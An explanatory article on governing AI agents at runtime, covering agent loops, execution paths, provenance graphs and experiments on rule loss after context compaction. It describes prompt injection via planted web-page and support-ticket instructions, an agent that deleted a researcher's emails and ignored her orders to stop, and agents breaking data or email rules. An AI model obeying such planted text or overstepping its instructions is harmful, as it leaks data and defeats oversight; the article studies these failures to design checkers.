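# Execution paths in AI agents: why the governance of a step depends on the steps before it

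## What happens when an AI agent carries out a task?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task by having a large language model choose one action after another. A person states the task in ordinary language, such as "fix the failing tests" or "prepare the quarterly report". The system then reads files, queries databases, opens web pages or sends messages until the model returns a final answer. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), the defining feature of an agent is that a language model determines the actions, their order and their number during the task. An organisation that runs an agent has to decide which actions to permit, which is harder than with ordinary software because whether an action is acceptable can depend on what the agent did earlier in the same task.

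### The loop

The *model* takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send a message on its own, so it needs *tools*, which are functions in other software. Some tools gather information, for example by reading an email, and others change something in the world, for example by making a bank transfer (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Sapien*). The *harness* is an ordinary program, with no intelligence of its own, that sits between the model and the tools. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes the harness as controlling what the model sees, which tools it can call and when the work continues. The *context* is the text that the harness gives the model at a given call. It usually holds standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the user's request and a record of what has happened so far.

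*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The harness assembles the context and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the context and sends the longer text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call, which ends the run. A *run* is one execution of one task, from the request to success or failure. GitHub describes the same cycle for its own command-line agent, as does Anthropic for Claude Code.

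Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a user who types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of program code. The model first requests a run of the test suite, and the harness returns three failures. The model then requests the code file and the file of tests. With both in its context, it requests an edit and a second run of the tests, which now pass. Its fourth reply is plain text reporting the fix, and the loop stops. The user specified none of these actions, and the model chose each one after receiving the results of those before it.

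Most office tasks take longer than that. Bolin mentions that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, and Kaptein and colleagues have seen runs with thousands of steps. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, so on a long run the harness must at some point replace older material with a summary. Operators can cap the number of cycles or the money spent, but Anthropic's software development kit sets neither cap by default.

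Some harnesses give the model a tool for *delegation*, which means starting another agent to do part of the task. The second agent goes through its own loop and returns a result.

In this loop, the model only requests actions, and the harness executes them. Anyone who wants to control an agent can therefore have other software step in between the request and the execution, and vendors have built in support for this. In Anthropic's kit, an operator can install a "hook", code that inspects a tool call before it runs and can alter or block it. If a hook blocks the call, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's output, and it typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

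### A quarterly report

This example slightly expands one from Kaptein and colleagues, in which an agent prepares a quarterly report. Two weeks after the end of the quarter, a manager asks the agent to prepare the report and send it out. The agent has tools for the customer database, the finance system, the web and the company's email. The model first requests a query of the customer database, and the harness returns a list of accounts won and lost. The model then requests the quarter's revenue and profit from the finance system, and the harness adds these figures, which the company has not yet released, to the context. Next, the model fetches two competitors' price pages from the web for a price comparison. It then drafts the report and proposes to email the draft to an address outside the company.

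Before the email goes out, the harness holds a request with a recipient, a subject line and an attachment, and a person or a program has to decide whether to execute it. The address may belong to the company's auditor, who is entitled to the figures, or to a customer on an old mailing list. It may also belong to an attacker who has planted an instruction on one of the competitor pages for any AI system that reads the page to send its work to that address. The harness puts the page into the context along with everything else, and the model may follow the planted instruction as though the manager had written it. This is *prompt injection*, and Tiffany and colleagues regard it as the main way for an attacker to turn an agent against its user. They add that existing safeguards still fail against it. Agents can also do harm without an attacker. They cite a web-browsing agent that met a "not found"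 result during a search, found the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

The company presumably has a rule about this, for instance that unreleased financial figures may not leave the company without approval. A *policy* is a rule that determines whether a proposed action is acceptable. The manager could write the rule into the agent's instructions, which would make a breach less likely. But as Kaptein and colleagues point out, nothing would stop the email if the model proposed it anyway. Enforcing policies requires a *checker*, a component outside the agent that applies them to each proposed action before the harness carries it out.

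The simplest policy a checker can apply is an *allow-list*, a list of the tools an agent may use whatever it has done before. An agent with no email tool on its list cannot send email. But one list may not suit every task, which Tiffany and colleagues illustrate with a personal assistant that has a tool for sending money. The assistant needs that tool to refund someone who paid the user last week, but not to summarize her inbox, when a payment would be theft. A list used for both tasks must either include the tool, so that the agent could send money while summarizing the inbox, or omit it and prevent the refund. Writing a separate list for each task would not help the company in the example, because preparing the report and sending it out requires the databases, the web and the email tool, so even a list made for that task would allow the email.

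(The term needs some care when reading vendors' documentation. The setting that Anthropic calls "allowed tools" only spares the listed tools a request for permission. Other tools stay available, subject to approval, and a separate setting blocks tools outright.)

### Why nobody can write the sequence down beforehand

Companies automated their reports long before language models existed. A programmer wrote a script that queried the customer database, pulled the finance figures, downloaded the price pages, filled in a template and mailed the result to a fixed address. The script called the same programs in the same order every quarter. A compliance officer could read it once, see that unreleased figures went to that address, and approve it or have it changed. If the script contained branches ("if the price page is down, use last quarter's"), a patient reader could list them all from the code.

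Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes the same distinction between *workflows*, in which code sets the path in advance even if some steps call a language model, and agents, in which the model directs the process. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended problems in which nobody can foresee how many steps the work will take. Much of what a company gains by using an agent therefore comes from the lack of a fixed sequence, and a control that imposed one would turn the agent back into a script.

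Part of the variation between runs comes from changes outside the agent. For example, a price page may be down one morning, so the model looks for the prices elsewhere, or a database may have gained a column since last week. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains for readers without a technical background why runs can differ even when nothing outside has changed. A language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early in a reply can lead to a different search query or tool, whose output then enters the context for everything that follows. Fixing the random draws makes a single model call repeatable only if the context, the model and the numerical details of the computation also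 stay the same. Customers of a hosted model do not control those numerical details, and model settings cannot prevent outside changes, such as changes to a web page.

An agent given the same task several times can take different steps from one run to the next. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 trivia-style questions that required facts from several passages. Although the agent had only three tools (search, retrieve a document, and finish), ten runs of the same question produced an average of 2.3 distinct sequences of actions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 with Llama 3.1 70B, the lowest and highest of the four models. The shortest run was on average 22 percent shorter than the longest for Claude and 65 percent shorter for Llama. In a smaller trial of 20 questions with five runs each, setting randomness to zero reduced the variation.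 Two models then repeated a single sequence, while GPT-5 still averaged 1.4 and Llama 2.3. The test favoured consistency because its documents never changed.

An AI agent may reach the same result by different paths. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced ten runs of a simulated household task in which an agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. The agent began by looking around the room in five runs, while in the other five it went straight to a countertop. In all ten, it later reached a second countertop, took identical actions from there on, and succeeded.

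There is also evidence that agents vary less on routine office work. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, collected 1,140 runs of 19 tasks such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tools across repeated runs scored 0.87 and the inputs to those tools scored 0.69. Differences in tool order also lower the score for inputs, because two runs that call different tools at the same position count as having no inputs in common. The models in the study are a generation or more old, so the exact values may not carry over to newer ones. Yagubyan found that differences in the inputs had no significant bearing on whether the task succeeded, but they may still matter to a checker. The recipient of an email is an input, so two runs that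 both end in "send email" can differ in the very detail a policy covers. Inputs also varied more when the request was vague, as "Prepare the quarterly report and send it out" would be. They scored 0.52 on vague requests, compared with 0.72 on clearly specified tasks.

Small early choices can greatly change how well an agent does a task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on business software, restoring the software to the same starting state before every run. One model still scored 0.80 in one run of an expense reimbursement task and 0.10 in another. The paper attributes such swings to decisions like which application to open first or whether to retry a failed operation.

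An agent's compliance with rules can also vary from run to run. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had three coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They paired each agent with two models and ran each pairing 52 times under fixed settings. The instructions restricted which data the program could learn from. Of the 312 runs, 302 complied, and the ten that did not included the seven highest scores. At that overall rate, someone who watched three runs would see no violations about nine times in ten, so a few clean trial runs are weak grounds for letting an agent work unchecked.

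The agent could likewise produce the manager's report in many ways. In one run, it reads the finance system before the web, and in another, after it. In a third, it never opens the finance system because it finds last quarter's published results and uses those. In a fourth, it delegates the drafting to a second agent. Any of these runs may end with a proposed email to the same outside address. The company could not have listed every possible run in advance, whereas it could have done so for a script. The checker has to judge the email during one particular run. What must it know about the earlier steps to do so?

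## How is a run written down as a path of typed steps?

To judge the email by what the agent did earlier, a checker needs a record of the earlier steps that a program can search. Kaptein and colleagues write a run as an *execution path*, P = (s1, s2, ..., sn), a finite sequence of steps in the order they happened. Other papers call it a trajectory. Each step is a triple, si = (type, input, output). For a query of the customer database, the type is a tool call, the input is the query, and the output is the list of accounts the database returned.

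During a run, the steps completed so far form a *partial path*. The next action the agent requests is a *proposed step*, which has a type and an input but no output, because the harness has not executed it. The email in the example is a proposed step, so the checker can read its recipient and attachment but has no information about whether it will bounce or who will forward it.

The paper, from March 2026, is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan both list an affiliation with Kyvvu, a Dutch company developing the kind of checker the paper recommends, and the paper describes Kyvvu's product as an example. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about the claim that organisations need such a product. It matters less for the notation, which anyone can test on difficult cases.

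### Three types of step

A call to a language model is a *stochastic* step. Its output can differ between identical calls and depends on everything in the context, including any text an attacker has planted there. A call to an outside tool or system in a fixed format is a *deterministic* step. Examples are database queries, web fetches, emails, and reads and writes of the agent's memory. The concern with these calls is which data they read, change or send. Delegation to a second agent is a *composite* step, because that agent takes its own steps, which form a *sub-path*. The concerns about model calls and tool calls also apply within the sub-path, and there is the further problem of how much the first agent's record should include about it.

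Kaptein and colleagues chose these types for the concerns they raise, so they may not match how engineers build an agent. A model call's only effect outside the agent is to disclose the context to whoever hosts the model. Emails, payments and deletions happen in tool calls, so those are the steps a checker most needs to be able to stop. Model calls belong in the path because they carry content from one tool to the next.

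Real policies need finer types than these three. An allow-list has to distinguish the email tool from the finance system, although a call to either is a deterministic step. Kaptein and colleagues expect working systems to subdivide the types, and their sample policies test for particular kinds of step, such as a check for personal data or a human approval. Even a finer label can miss part of what a tool does. Fetching a web page reads data, but it also sends a web address to someone else's server, and a model could write the revenue figures into that address.

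Kaptein and colleagues don't give human input a fourth type, because it resembles the output of either a tool or a model. A manager who clicks "approve" gives one of a few possible answers in a fixed format, much as a tool does. If the manager instead types "fine, but leave out the margins and copy in the auditor", the result is free text that nobody could have predicted, like a model's output. For a policy that requires approval, it matters only that the approval appears in the path. However, the manager's free text now has the same type as a model's output, even though only the manager has the authority to permit the email. A working system would need a further label for who supplied the text.

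Every path ends in one of two *terminal states*, success or failure, and the paper assumes that every run reaches one of them. Failure covers tasks that the agent could not complete and runs that a person or the checker stopped. The end of the agent loop does not show which state the run reached, because the model's last reply may describe a finished task, a failure or a success that never happened. Someone has to compare the result with the request before recording a success.

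### The quarterly report as a path

Here is the run from the quarterly report, up to the point where the checker has to decide about the email.

| Step | Type | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Model call | Standing instructions, list of tools, the manager's request | Request to query the customer database |
| s2 | Tool call (customer database) | The query | Accounts won and lost |
| s3 | Model call | The context, now with the accounts | Request for the quarter's revenue and profit |
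| s4 | Tool call (finance system) | The request for figures | Unreleased revenue and profit |
| s5 | Model call | The context, now with the figures | Request for two competitors' price pages |
| s6 | Tool call (web fetch) | Two web addresses | The text of both pages |
| s7 | Model call | The context, now with the pages | The draft report and a request to email it |
| Proposed send | Tool call (email) | Recipient, subject line, attachment | None yet |

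Model calls have much larger inputs than tool calls because each one takes in the whole context. The unreleased figures, which are the output of s4, therefore appear again in the inputs of s5 and s7. A tool receives only what the model has written into the request, so the figures can leave the company by email only if the model copies them into the message or its attachment at s7.

Another run of the same task would give a different table. If the agent had delegated the drafting, for example, s7 would be a request to start a second agent, and the next row would be a composite step with a sub-path inside it.

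### Where one step ends and the next begins

Kaptein and colleagues leave the size of a step to whoever builds the system. They assume only that steps are small enough for each decision relevant to a policy, such as a tool call, a data access or a message to an outsider, to appear separately. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list levels of detail from the whole run down to the single token. They consider records of whole runs enough for a rough audit, but say that preventing unsafe actions requires records of each tool call and its individual inputs. Recording the finest levels takes the most resources.

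Step boundaries can easily be too coarse. Row s6, for example, records two web pages as one step. If one page contains a planted instruction, a policy that labels outputs as trusted or untrusted has to give both pages the same label. Recording each page as its own step would solve this but make the path longer.

Generated code is a harder case. Suppose that at s1 the model writes a forty-line program that queries both databases, downloads the price pages, fills in a template and mails the result, and the harness then runs it. The path has two steps. The first is a model call, and the second is a tool call of type "run code", with the program as its input and the word "done" as its output. A policy against emailing outsiders after a finance read would not be triggered, because the path records neither a finance read nor an email. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that a policy on steps cannot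 detect a violation inside a step.

The checker can read the program's text before the harness runs it, which may expose a crude violation. This is not always enough, because a program can take the recipient's address from a file or web page that it opens only while running. Kaptein and colleagues suggest two remedies. The organisation can treat the program as a composite step, with a sub-path and checks of its own, or run it in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that reports each request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. They consider connecting such a sandbox to a checker an unsolved engineering problem. Part of the difficulty is probably translating a report that the program connected to a particular server into the terms of the company's policy, which is about sending unreleased figures to outsiders.

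Coding agents routinely run code freely, though Kaptein and colleagues thought in March 2026 that most agents in large companies could not. In Anthropic's example of the failing tests, the second test run was a single tool call that executed code the model had just written.

The word "deterministic" can also mislead, because the definition requires only that a call follow a fixed format, not that it return the same result each time. A competitor's price page can change between two fetches, and the finance system will return a different profit after an accountant corrects an entry. Someone who misunderstands the label might discard the output, expecting to recover it later by repeating the call. The triple prevents this loss by recording the output that the harness observed at the time. A search service that returns a summary written by its own language model fits the scheme less well. The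 path shows one tool call, but an instruction planted on any page that the service read could have shaped the summary. An organisation would do well to treat that output with the same suspicion as a model's.

Parallel tool calls don't fit neatly into a sequence. Many models can request several calls in one reply, and the harness may run them at the same time. Suppose a policy caps refunds at 500 euros per run, and the model requests two refunds of 400 euros at once. If the checker compares each request only with the steps completed so far, it finds no earlier refund and allows both. To enforce the cap, it has to check the requests one at a time and count each refund it allows as already paid.

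Parallel calls can also cause false alarms. If the model requests a read of the finance figures and an email to an outsider in the same reply, the read may finish before the email goes out. A policy that checks only the order of steps would block the email. Yet the email cannot contain the figures from that read, because the model wrote it before they arrived.

Data can also remain in memory after a run ends. Suppose the agent saves the quarter's revenue in its long-term memory while preparing the report. A week later, before the company has published its results, another employee asks the agent to write a customer newsletter, and the agent reads the note. Memory reads and writes are deterministic steps, so the write appears in the report's path and the read in the newsletter's path. But the newsletter's path contains no call to the finance system. A policy that checks only for that call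 will allow the newsletter to go out with the unpublished revenue in it, unless the note carries a label recording where its contents came from. Wang and colleagues devote a separate part of their survey to memory because the record of an item's origin has to survive every later update and retrieval. If the memory store overwrites old notes without keeping versions, someone has to infer the link between the old note and the new one.

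### What came before and what fed into what

In the newsletter example, the sequence shows which steps came before the email but not which of them contributed to it. This is a general limit of sequences. In *AGENTTRAILS*, Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out that two neighbouring calls in a log may be unrelated, while a late call may use a file from many steps earlier.

A *provenance graph* records these connections. In the version Wang and colleagues define, some nodes are events, such as a tool call, each with an actor and a time period. Other nodes are pieces of content, such as a tool's output, that can be compared with other content. A "generate" edge links an event to the content it produced, and a "use" edge links content to an event that took it in. Other edges record relations such as one text supporting or contradicting another. Timestamps record the order of events, and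 no edge means "came before", so two parallel calls can appear in the graph without an edge between them, and nobody has to invent an order for them.

(Kaptein and colleagues also mention a graph, but theirs contains every run that an agent could possibly have, with each path as one walk through it. For a realistic agent, nobody knows that graph, and it may be infinite.)

In the provenance graph of the quarterly report, the first edge runs from the manager's request to s1, which generates the database query. The query feeds s2, which generates the list of accounts. The manager's request and the accounts feed s3, which generates the request for figures. That request feeds s4, which generates the revenue and profit figures. The manager's request, the accounts and the figures feed s5, which generates two web addresses. The addresses feed s6, which generates the text of the pages. Four edges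 run into s7, from the manager's request, the accounts, the figures and the pages. The standing instructions and the model's own earlier replies would add a few more. Step s7 generates the email, and if the checker allows the send, a last edge would join the email to it.

For this question, the graph is barely more informative than the table. Everything the agent had read leads into the email, because the harness put it all into the context at s7. A "use" edge records that the model received the figures, whether or not they affected what it wrote. Wang and colleagues therefore define a "depend on" edge for cases where the result would have been different without the source. No log contains these edges. Finding them requires rerunning the step without the figures or tracking how information spreads through the run. The model's own account of its sources is weaker evidence, since it may cite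 a page it did not use or omit a memory it acted on.

Comparing content takes less work as a way to find connections. AgentTrails, a workshop prototype by Wu and colleagues, leaves out the model calls and links a tool call directly to an earlier tool output when the call's input contains an identifier from that output, such as a file name, a web address or a storage number. In one demonstration, an agent solved a physics problem with a long series of calculations. The graph showed several independent quantities feeding into one constant, which then fed two further calculations. This pattern was hard to see in the log, where other calls could separate the related ones.

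The same kind of matching could show where the email recipient's address came from. If the address appears word for word on a competitor's page, an edge would run from s6 to the send, which would be a good reason for the checker to stop it. If the address comes from the customer database, the edge would run from s2. The steps are in the same order in both cases, so a policy based only on order could not distinguish them.

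Exact matching fails when the model rephrases something. A revenue of 4,213,877 euros in the finance system may become "about 4.2 million" in the report. AgentTrails collects these looser matches as candidates, has a language model review them, and keeps the exact links distinguishable from the rest. It works from stored logs after the run, so it can't stop an email from being sent. Wu and colleagues labelled 234 links in ten logs by hand as a standard for measuring its accuracy, but they give no figures and say only that early results are promising.

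A policy based on the sequence of steps blocks an email to an outsider after a finance read, even if the message contains only a lunch invitation. A policy based on inferred links between steps would allow the invitation, but it would also allow a leak whenever the inference missed a link. The sequence is therefore the safer basis where a leak would do serious harm, while the graph of inferred links is more useful for narrower questions, such as where the recipient's address came from.

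### The same types in monitoring software

Many companies already use the formats of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, to record what their software does. The basic unit in these formats is the *span*, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. A span can contain other spans. OpenTelemetry also publishes *semantic conventions*, which standardize the names of operations and fields so that one vendor's software can interpret another's records.

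The conventions for AI systems match the three types closely. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define one span for a call to a model and another, "execute_tool", for a tool call. Searches of a document collection have their own span, a subdivision of the kind Kaptein and colleagues expected. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the counterpart of delegation is "invoke_agent", which distinguishes agents that run as a remote service from agents that run inside the caller's own program. This affects the path because a company can record every step of an agent in its own program, but a remote service may return only the result. In April 2026 the list of operations included none for human approval, so a company that wanted to record approvals would have had to enter them as tool calls or messages, much as Kaptein and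 colleagues propose.

A step in the path has a type, an input and an output, but OpenTelemetry's default settings keep little more than the type. Software that follows the conventions leaves out the model's instructions, inputs and outputs unless the operator asks for them, and the inputs and results of tool calls are optional too. This material is left out for good reason, since it is often sensitive and takes up a lot of storage. But if the email in the example had gone out, the default record would show only that the agent called the finance system and later the email tool, with the time of each call. Without the recipient or the attachment, a reviewer could confirm that the finance read came first but not whether the message went to the company's auditor or to a stranger. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under stricter access, and keeping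 a reference to it in the span.

The conventions are not final. OpenTelemetry (2026) opened a separate repository for them in May 2026, and *Moved*, a notice on its old documentation site, directs readers there. According to TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure, the conventions are still labeled "Development" in the new repository, as they were before the move. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists additions or revisions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.41 split "invoke_agent" into separate spans for remote and in-process agents and added a span for workflows. Release 1.37 replaced the field that names the model's provider, so a policy that still checks the old field will find nothing in newer records and raise no alarm.

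## How do the outputs of early steps change later decisions?

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the outputs of earlier steps affect its later decisions only if the harness includes them in the context. When the model proposes the email at s7, the text that determines its reply includes the figures from s4 and the web pages from s6. A different page could have led to a different recipient, another search or no email. An early step can also change something outside the model, such as a file, but that change reaches the model only when a later tool call returns it as text.

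An earlier output in the context can supply data, carry instructions that someone planted, or contain a mistake that leads to more mistakes. Later decisions can also change because something has disappeared from the context, and the most serious loss for governance is losing a rule.

### Data and planted instructions

The context is meant to supply data to later steps, but it can also spread that data further than anyone intends. The unreleased figures stay in the context after s4, so any later message the model writes could contain them, even one unrelated to finance. Mistakes in the data spread too. If an accountant has mistyped the profit, the model may write a paragraph explaining a fall in profit that never happened.

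An output can also carry a prompt injection, whether it comes from a web page or another source, such as a support ticket. Kaptein and colleagues describe a customer service agent that retrieves a support ticket, looks up the customer's account, drafts a reply, checks the draft against company policy and sends it. Suppose an attacker submits a ticket that complains about a late delivery and ends with an instruction for the support system to include another customer's account details in its reply. The model receives the operator's instructions and the attacker's as one sequence of tokens, with at most some markers to show where each came from. If it follows both, it requests the other customer's account and writes the details into the reply.

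The agent's job is to read tickets and answer questions about accounts, and Kaptein and colleagues point out that neither action is a violation in itself. The disclosure results from the ticket's effect on later steps. This effect can be delayed, because the note stays in the context until the harness removes it. A ticket that the agent reads at the start of a long session could influence a reply to someone else dozens of steps later.

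### The model's own errors

Suppose for a moment that steps had no influence on one another. An agent that gets each step right with probability p would complete t steps without an error with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate H, the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls to a given level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

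At 99 percent accuracy per step, the chance of getting every step right falls to one half after about 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent after about 693. This calculation assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the run, but experiments show that for many models it changes.

The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. The context contained a dictionary matching common five-letter words to whole numbers between -99 and 99. At each turn the experimenters named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. In the main test, seven models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its attempts.

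Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on single turns still fell as the run went on. The context might have grown too long, or the earlier mistakes in it might have made new ones more likely. To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

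Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was entirely correct, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. But as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, their accuracy at that turn fell steadily, as it did for smaller models. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a record full of errors is most likely to continue with another error.

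The effect disappeared in "thinking" models, which developers have trained to reason at length before answering. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate at turn 100 whether every earlier answer was wrong or every one was right. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not remove the effect. The thinking models may have differed because their training rewarded getting the task right, or because the harness removed their reasoning from previous turns, so that they worked on each turn more independently. In the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. An agent can't always ignore its earlier steps. If it deleted a file at step 12, for example, it has to take the deletion into account at step 13.

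The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that self-conditioning, or something like it, was involved in roughly 20 percent of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). They looked for descriptions of agents repeating earlier mistakes, and they acknowledge that judging which steps are correct in such tasks is subjective.

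*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) also objects that the main experiment had no environment. A wrong total is only text, but an agent's failed action may also leave behind a half-written file or a duplicate booking. Deleting the failure from the context doesn't repair the file. In one case the paper reports, deleting the failed step and retrying from a clean context produced the most repeats of the failed call and did not raise the success rate. Without a record of the failure, the model presumably had no reason to try anything else.

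An agent that keeps a record of its earlier steps can still repeat their mistakes. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines agents built on small models that repeat a call they have just seen fail. It cites earlier work which found that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a model is to write it again. Wrong answers in the context can also mislead larger models. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), GPT-4.1's success rate on a spatial reasoning problem barely predicted its success rate on the same problem once the context contained two wrong answers (a rank correlation of 0.13). The correlation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.52. These correlations don't measure how far the success rates fell, but they suggest that a model can start failing on problems it would otherwise solve reliably.

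An earlier error may also help if the context shows how the agent recovered from it. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined runs in which an agent recovered from one error and later made another. Agents recovered from 76 percent of the later errors when they were of the same type as the first, and from 47.5 percent when they were of a different type. This does not prove that the agents learned from the first recovery, because some types of error may be easier to recover from. Such learning is plausible, though, because an agent's tools often return an error message, whereas nothing in the history of the running-sum experiment marked the wrong totals as wrong.

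### A value that the model has to carry

Policies sometimes depend on a running count, such as the total an agent has refunded so far. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested how well Qwen3-8B, a small model, keeps such a count with thinking turned off. The model received 400 records one at a time and had to begin each reply with the number of records so far. Its earlier replies stayed in the context, so it only had to add one to the last number it had written. It never got the count wrong in 20 runs, or 8,000 replies, and a repetition on a second machine gave the same result.

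Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The count went wrong in all 20 runs on both machines, and on one of them 5,072 of the 8,000 replies contained a wrong count. The replies also had to include the sum of two numbers from the current record, and errors in that sum did not measurably increase. The extra text did far more damage to the value that the model carried from step to step than to what it could read in the latest message. A list of the record codes that had already appeared also broke the count in all 20 runs, even though the model needed the list for another part of the task.

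In a follow-up, Serval added ten to the count in a single reply in the model's history, around step 100. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a line with the correct count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the true value within two steps. With the irrelevant text, 15 of 20 runs had a counting error, but none did when the same reminder preceded every message. Neutral text of the same length did not help. When the reminder appeared only once, after the first error, only four of the 15 runs that received it stayed correct to the end.

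This result comes from one small model on one artificial task, and thinking models may do better. The reminder was also always right, because the experimenter's software knew the true count. Serval notes that a working system would need a trusted outside source for the count. For a cap on refunds, such a source is easy to build, because the checker can add up the amounts in the refund calls that the harness has executed, without relying on the model for the total.

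### Rules that drop out of the context

*Compaction*, which replaces older context with a summary during a long run, can remove a rule from the context. A language model usually writes the summary, often the same model that is doing the task. The model must select what to keep before it is clear what the rest of the run will require.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent running on the OpenClaw software to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. It removed hundreds of emails. It didn't stop when she ordered it to, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her explanation that the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the size of her real inbox triggered compaction,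 which lost her instruction to wait.

That is Yue's own diagnosis. When she asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. But her question repeated the instruction, which put it back in the model's context, so the reply doesn't show whether the instruction was there during the deletions. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent then wrote the rule into a memory file whose contents survive compaction.

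Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. (They are a different group from the Wang and Zhang who surveyed records of agents' actions.) Their agent had to suggest which emails to delete from an inbox without deleting them. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, the agent received a message such as "continue" and deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule against deleting (37 percent), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8 percent).

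A larger experiment had similar results. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models from different developers on nine tasks. Each session opened with a rule, continued with a long stretch of harmless work and ended with a request the agent could not fulfil without breaking the rule. For example, one rule forbade email to anyone outside the company, and the final request was to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked the inputs of the agent's last tool call, such as the recipient's address, to decide whether the agent had broken the rule. Chen ran each task three times per model under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 sessions.

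No model broke a rule while the full context was in place. After a single compaction, the violation rate across all models was 30 percent. It reached 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, but was 4 percent for Gemini-3.5-flash and zero for GLM-5.1. To test whether losing the rule caused the violations, Chen had another model judge whether each summary still contained it. This check covered five of the seven models and included sessions in which someone had tampered with the material. The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it, and in 38 percent of the 315 where it did not.

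Compaction can remove a rule, but it also shortens and rewrites everything else, so Chen tested on GLM-5.1 whether the missing rule caused the violations. The model broke the rule 60 percent of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when the rule was put back into the same summary. Chen also had some models continue from summaries written by other models. GLM-5.1 had looked safe in the main experiment, but it broke the rule in 53 percent of sessions when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries. Much of its apparent reliability came from the quality of its own summaries. A company that switches to a cheaper model for the summaries could therefore change how well its agent follows rules, even if the agent's main model stays the same.

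Results varied widely across the nine rules. Chen distinguishes organisational rules, which forbid actions that would be normal elsewhere, from safety norms that models often follow without being told to.

| Rule | Kind | Rise in violations after compaction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | Organisational | 67 |
| Send no email outside the company | Organisational | 62 |
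| Send no status reports by email | Organisational | 43 |
| Buy nothing above 100 dollars | Organisational | 43 |
| Change databases only in the approved region | Organisational | 33 |
| Delete no production data | Safety norm | 14 |
| Read no secret access keys | Safety norm | 10 |
| Disclose no customer's social security number | Safety norm | 0 |
| Do not switch off security logging | Safety norm | 0 |

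On average, violations rose by 50 points for the organisational rules and by 6 for the safety norms, probably because training has already made models reluctant to delete production data, and compaction does not affect training. A model can't have learned one company's spending limit or its rule about unreleased figures in training, so it has those rules only as text in the context. A company that tests its agent with requests for social security numbers could easily conclude, mistakenly, that compaction is harmless.

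The effect of compaction also depends on how the rule enters the context. Many harnesses exclude the *system message*, which contains the operator's standing instructions, from compaction. When Chen put the organisational rules there, compaction caused no additional violations. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule came in a user's message, by 45 when it came from the agent's memory and by 33 when it came from a tool's output. The manager who types "don't send this to anyone before I've seen it" halfway through a run is giving the rule in a user's message, where compaction raised violations most.

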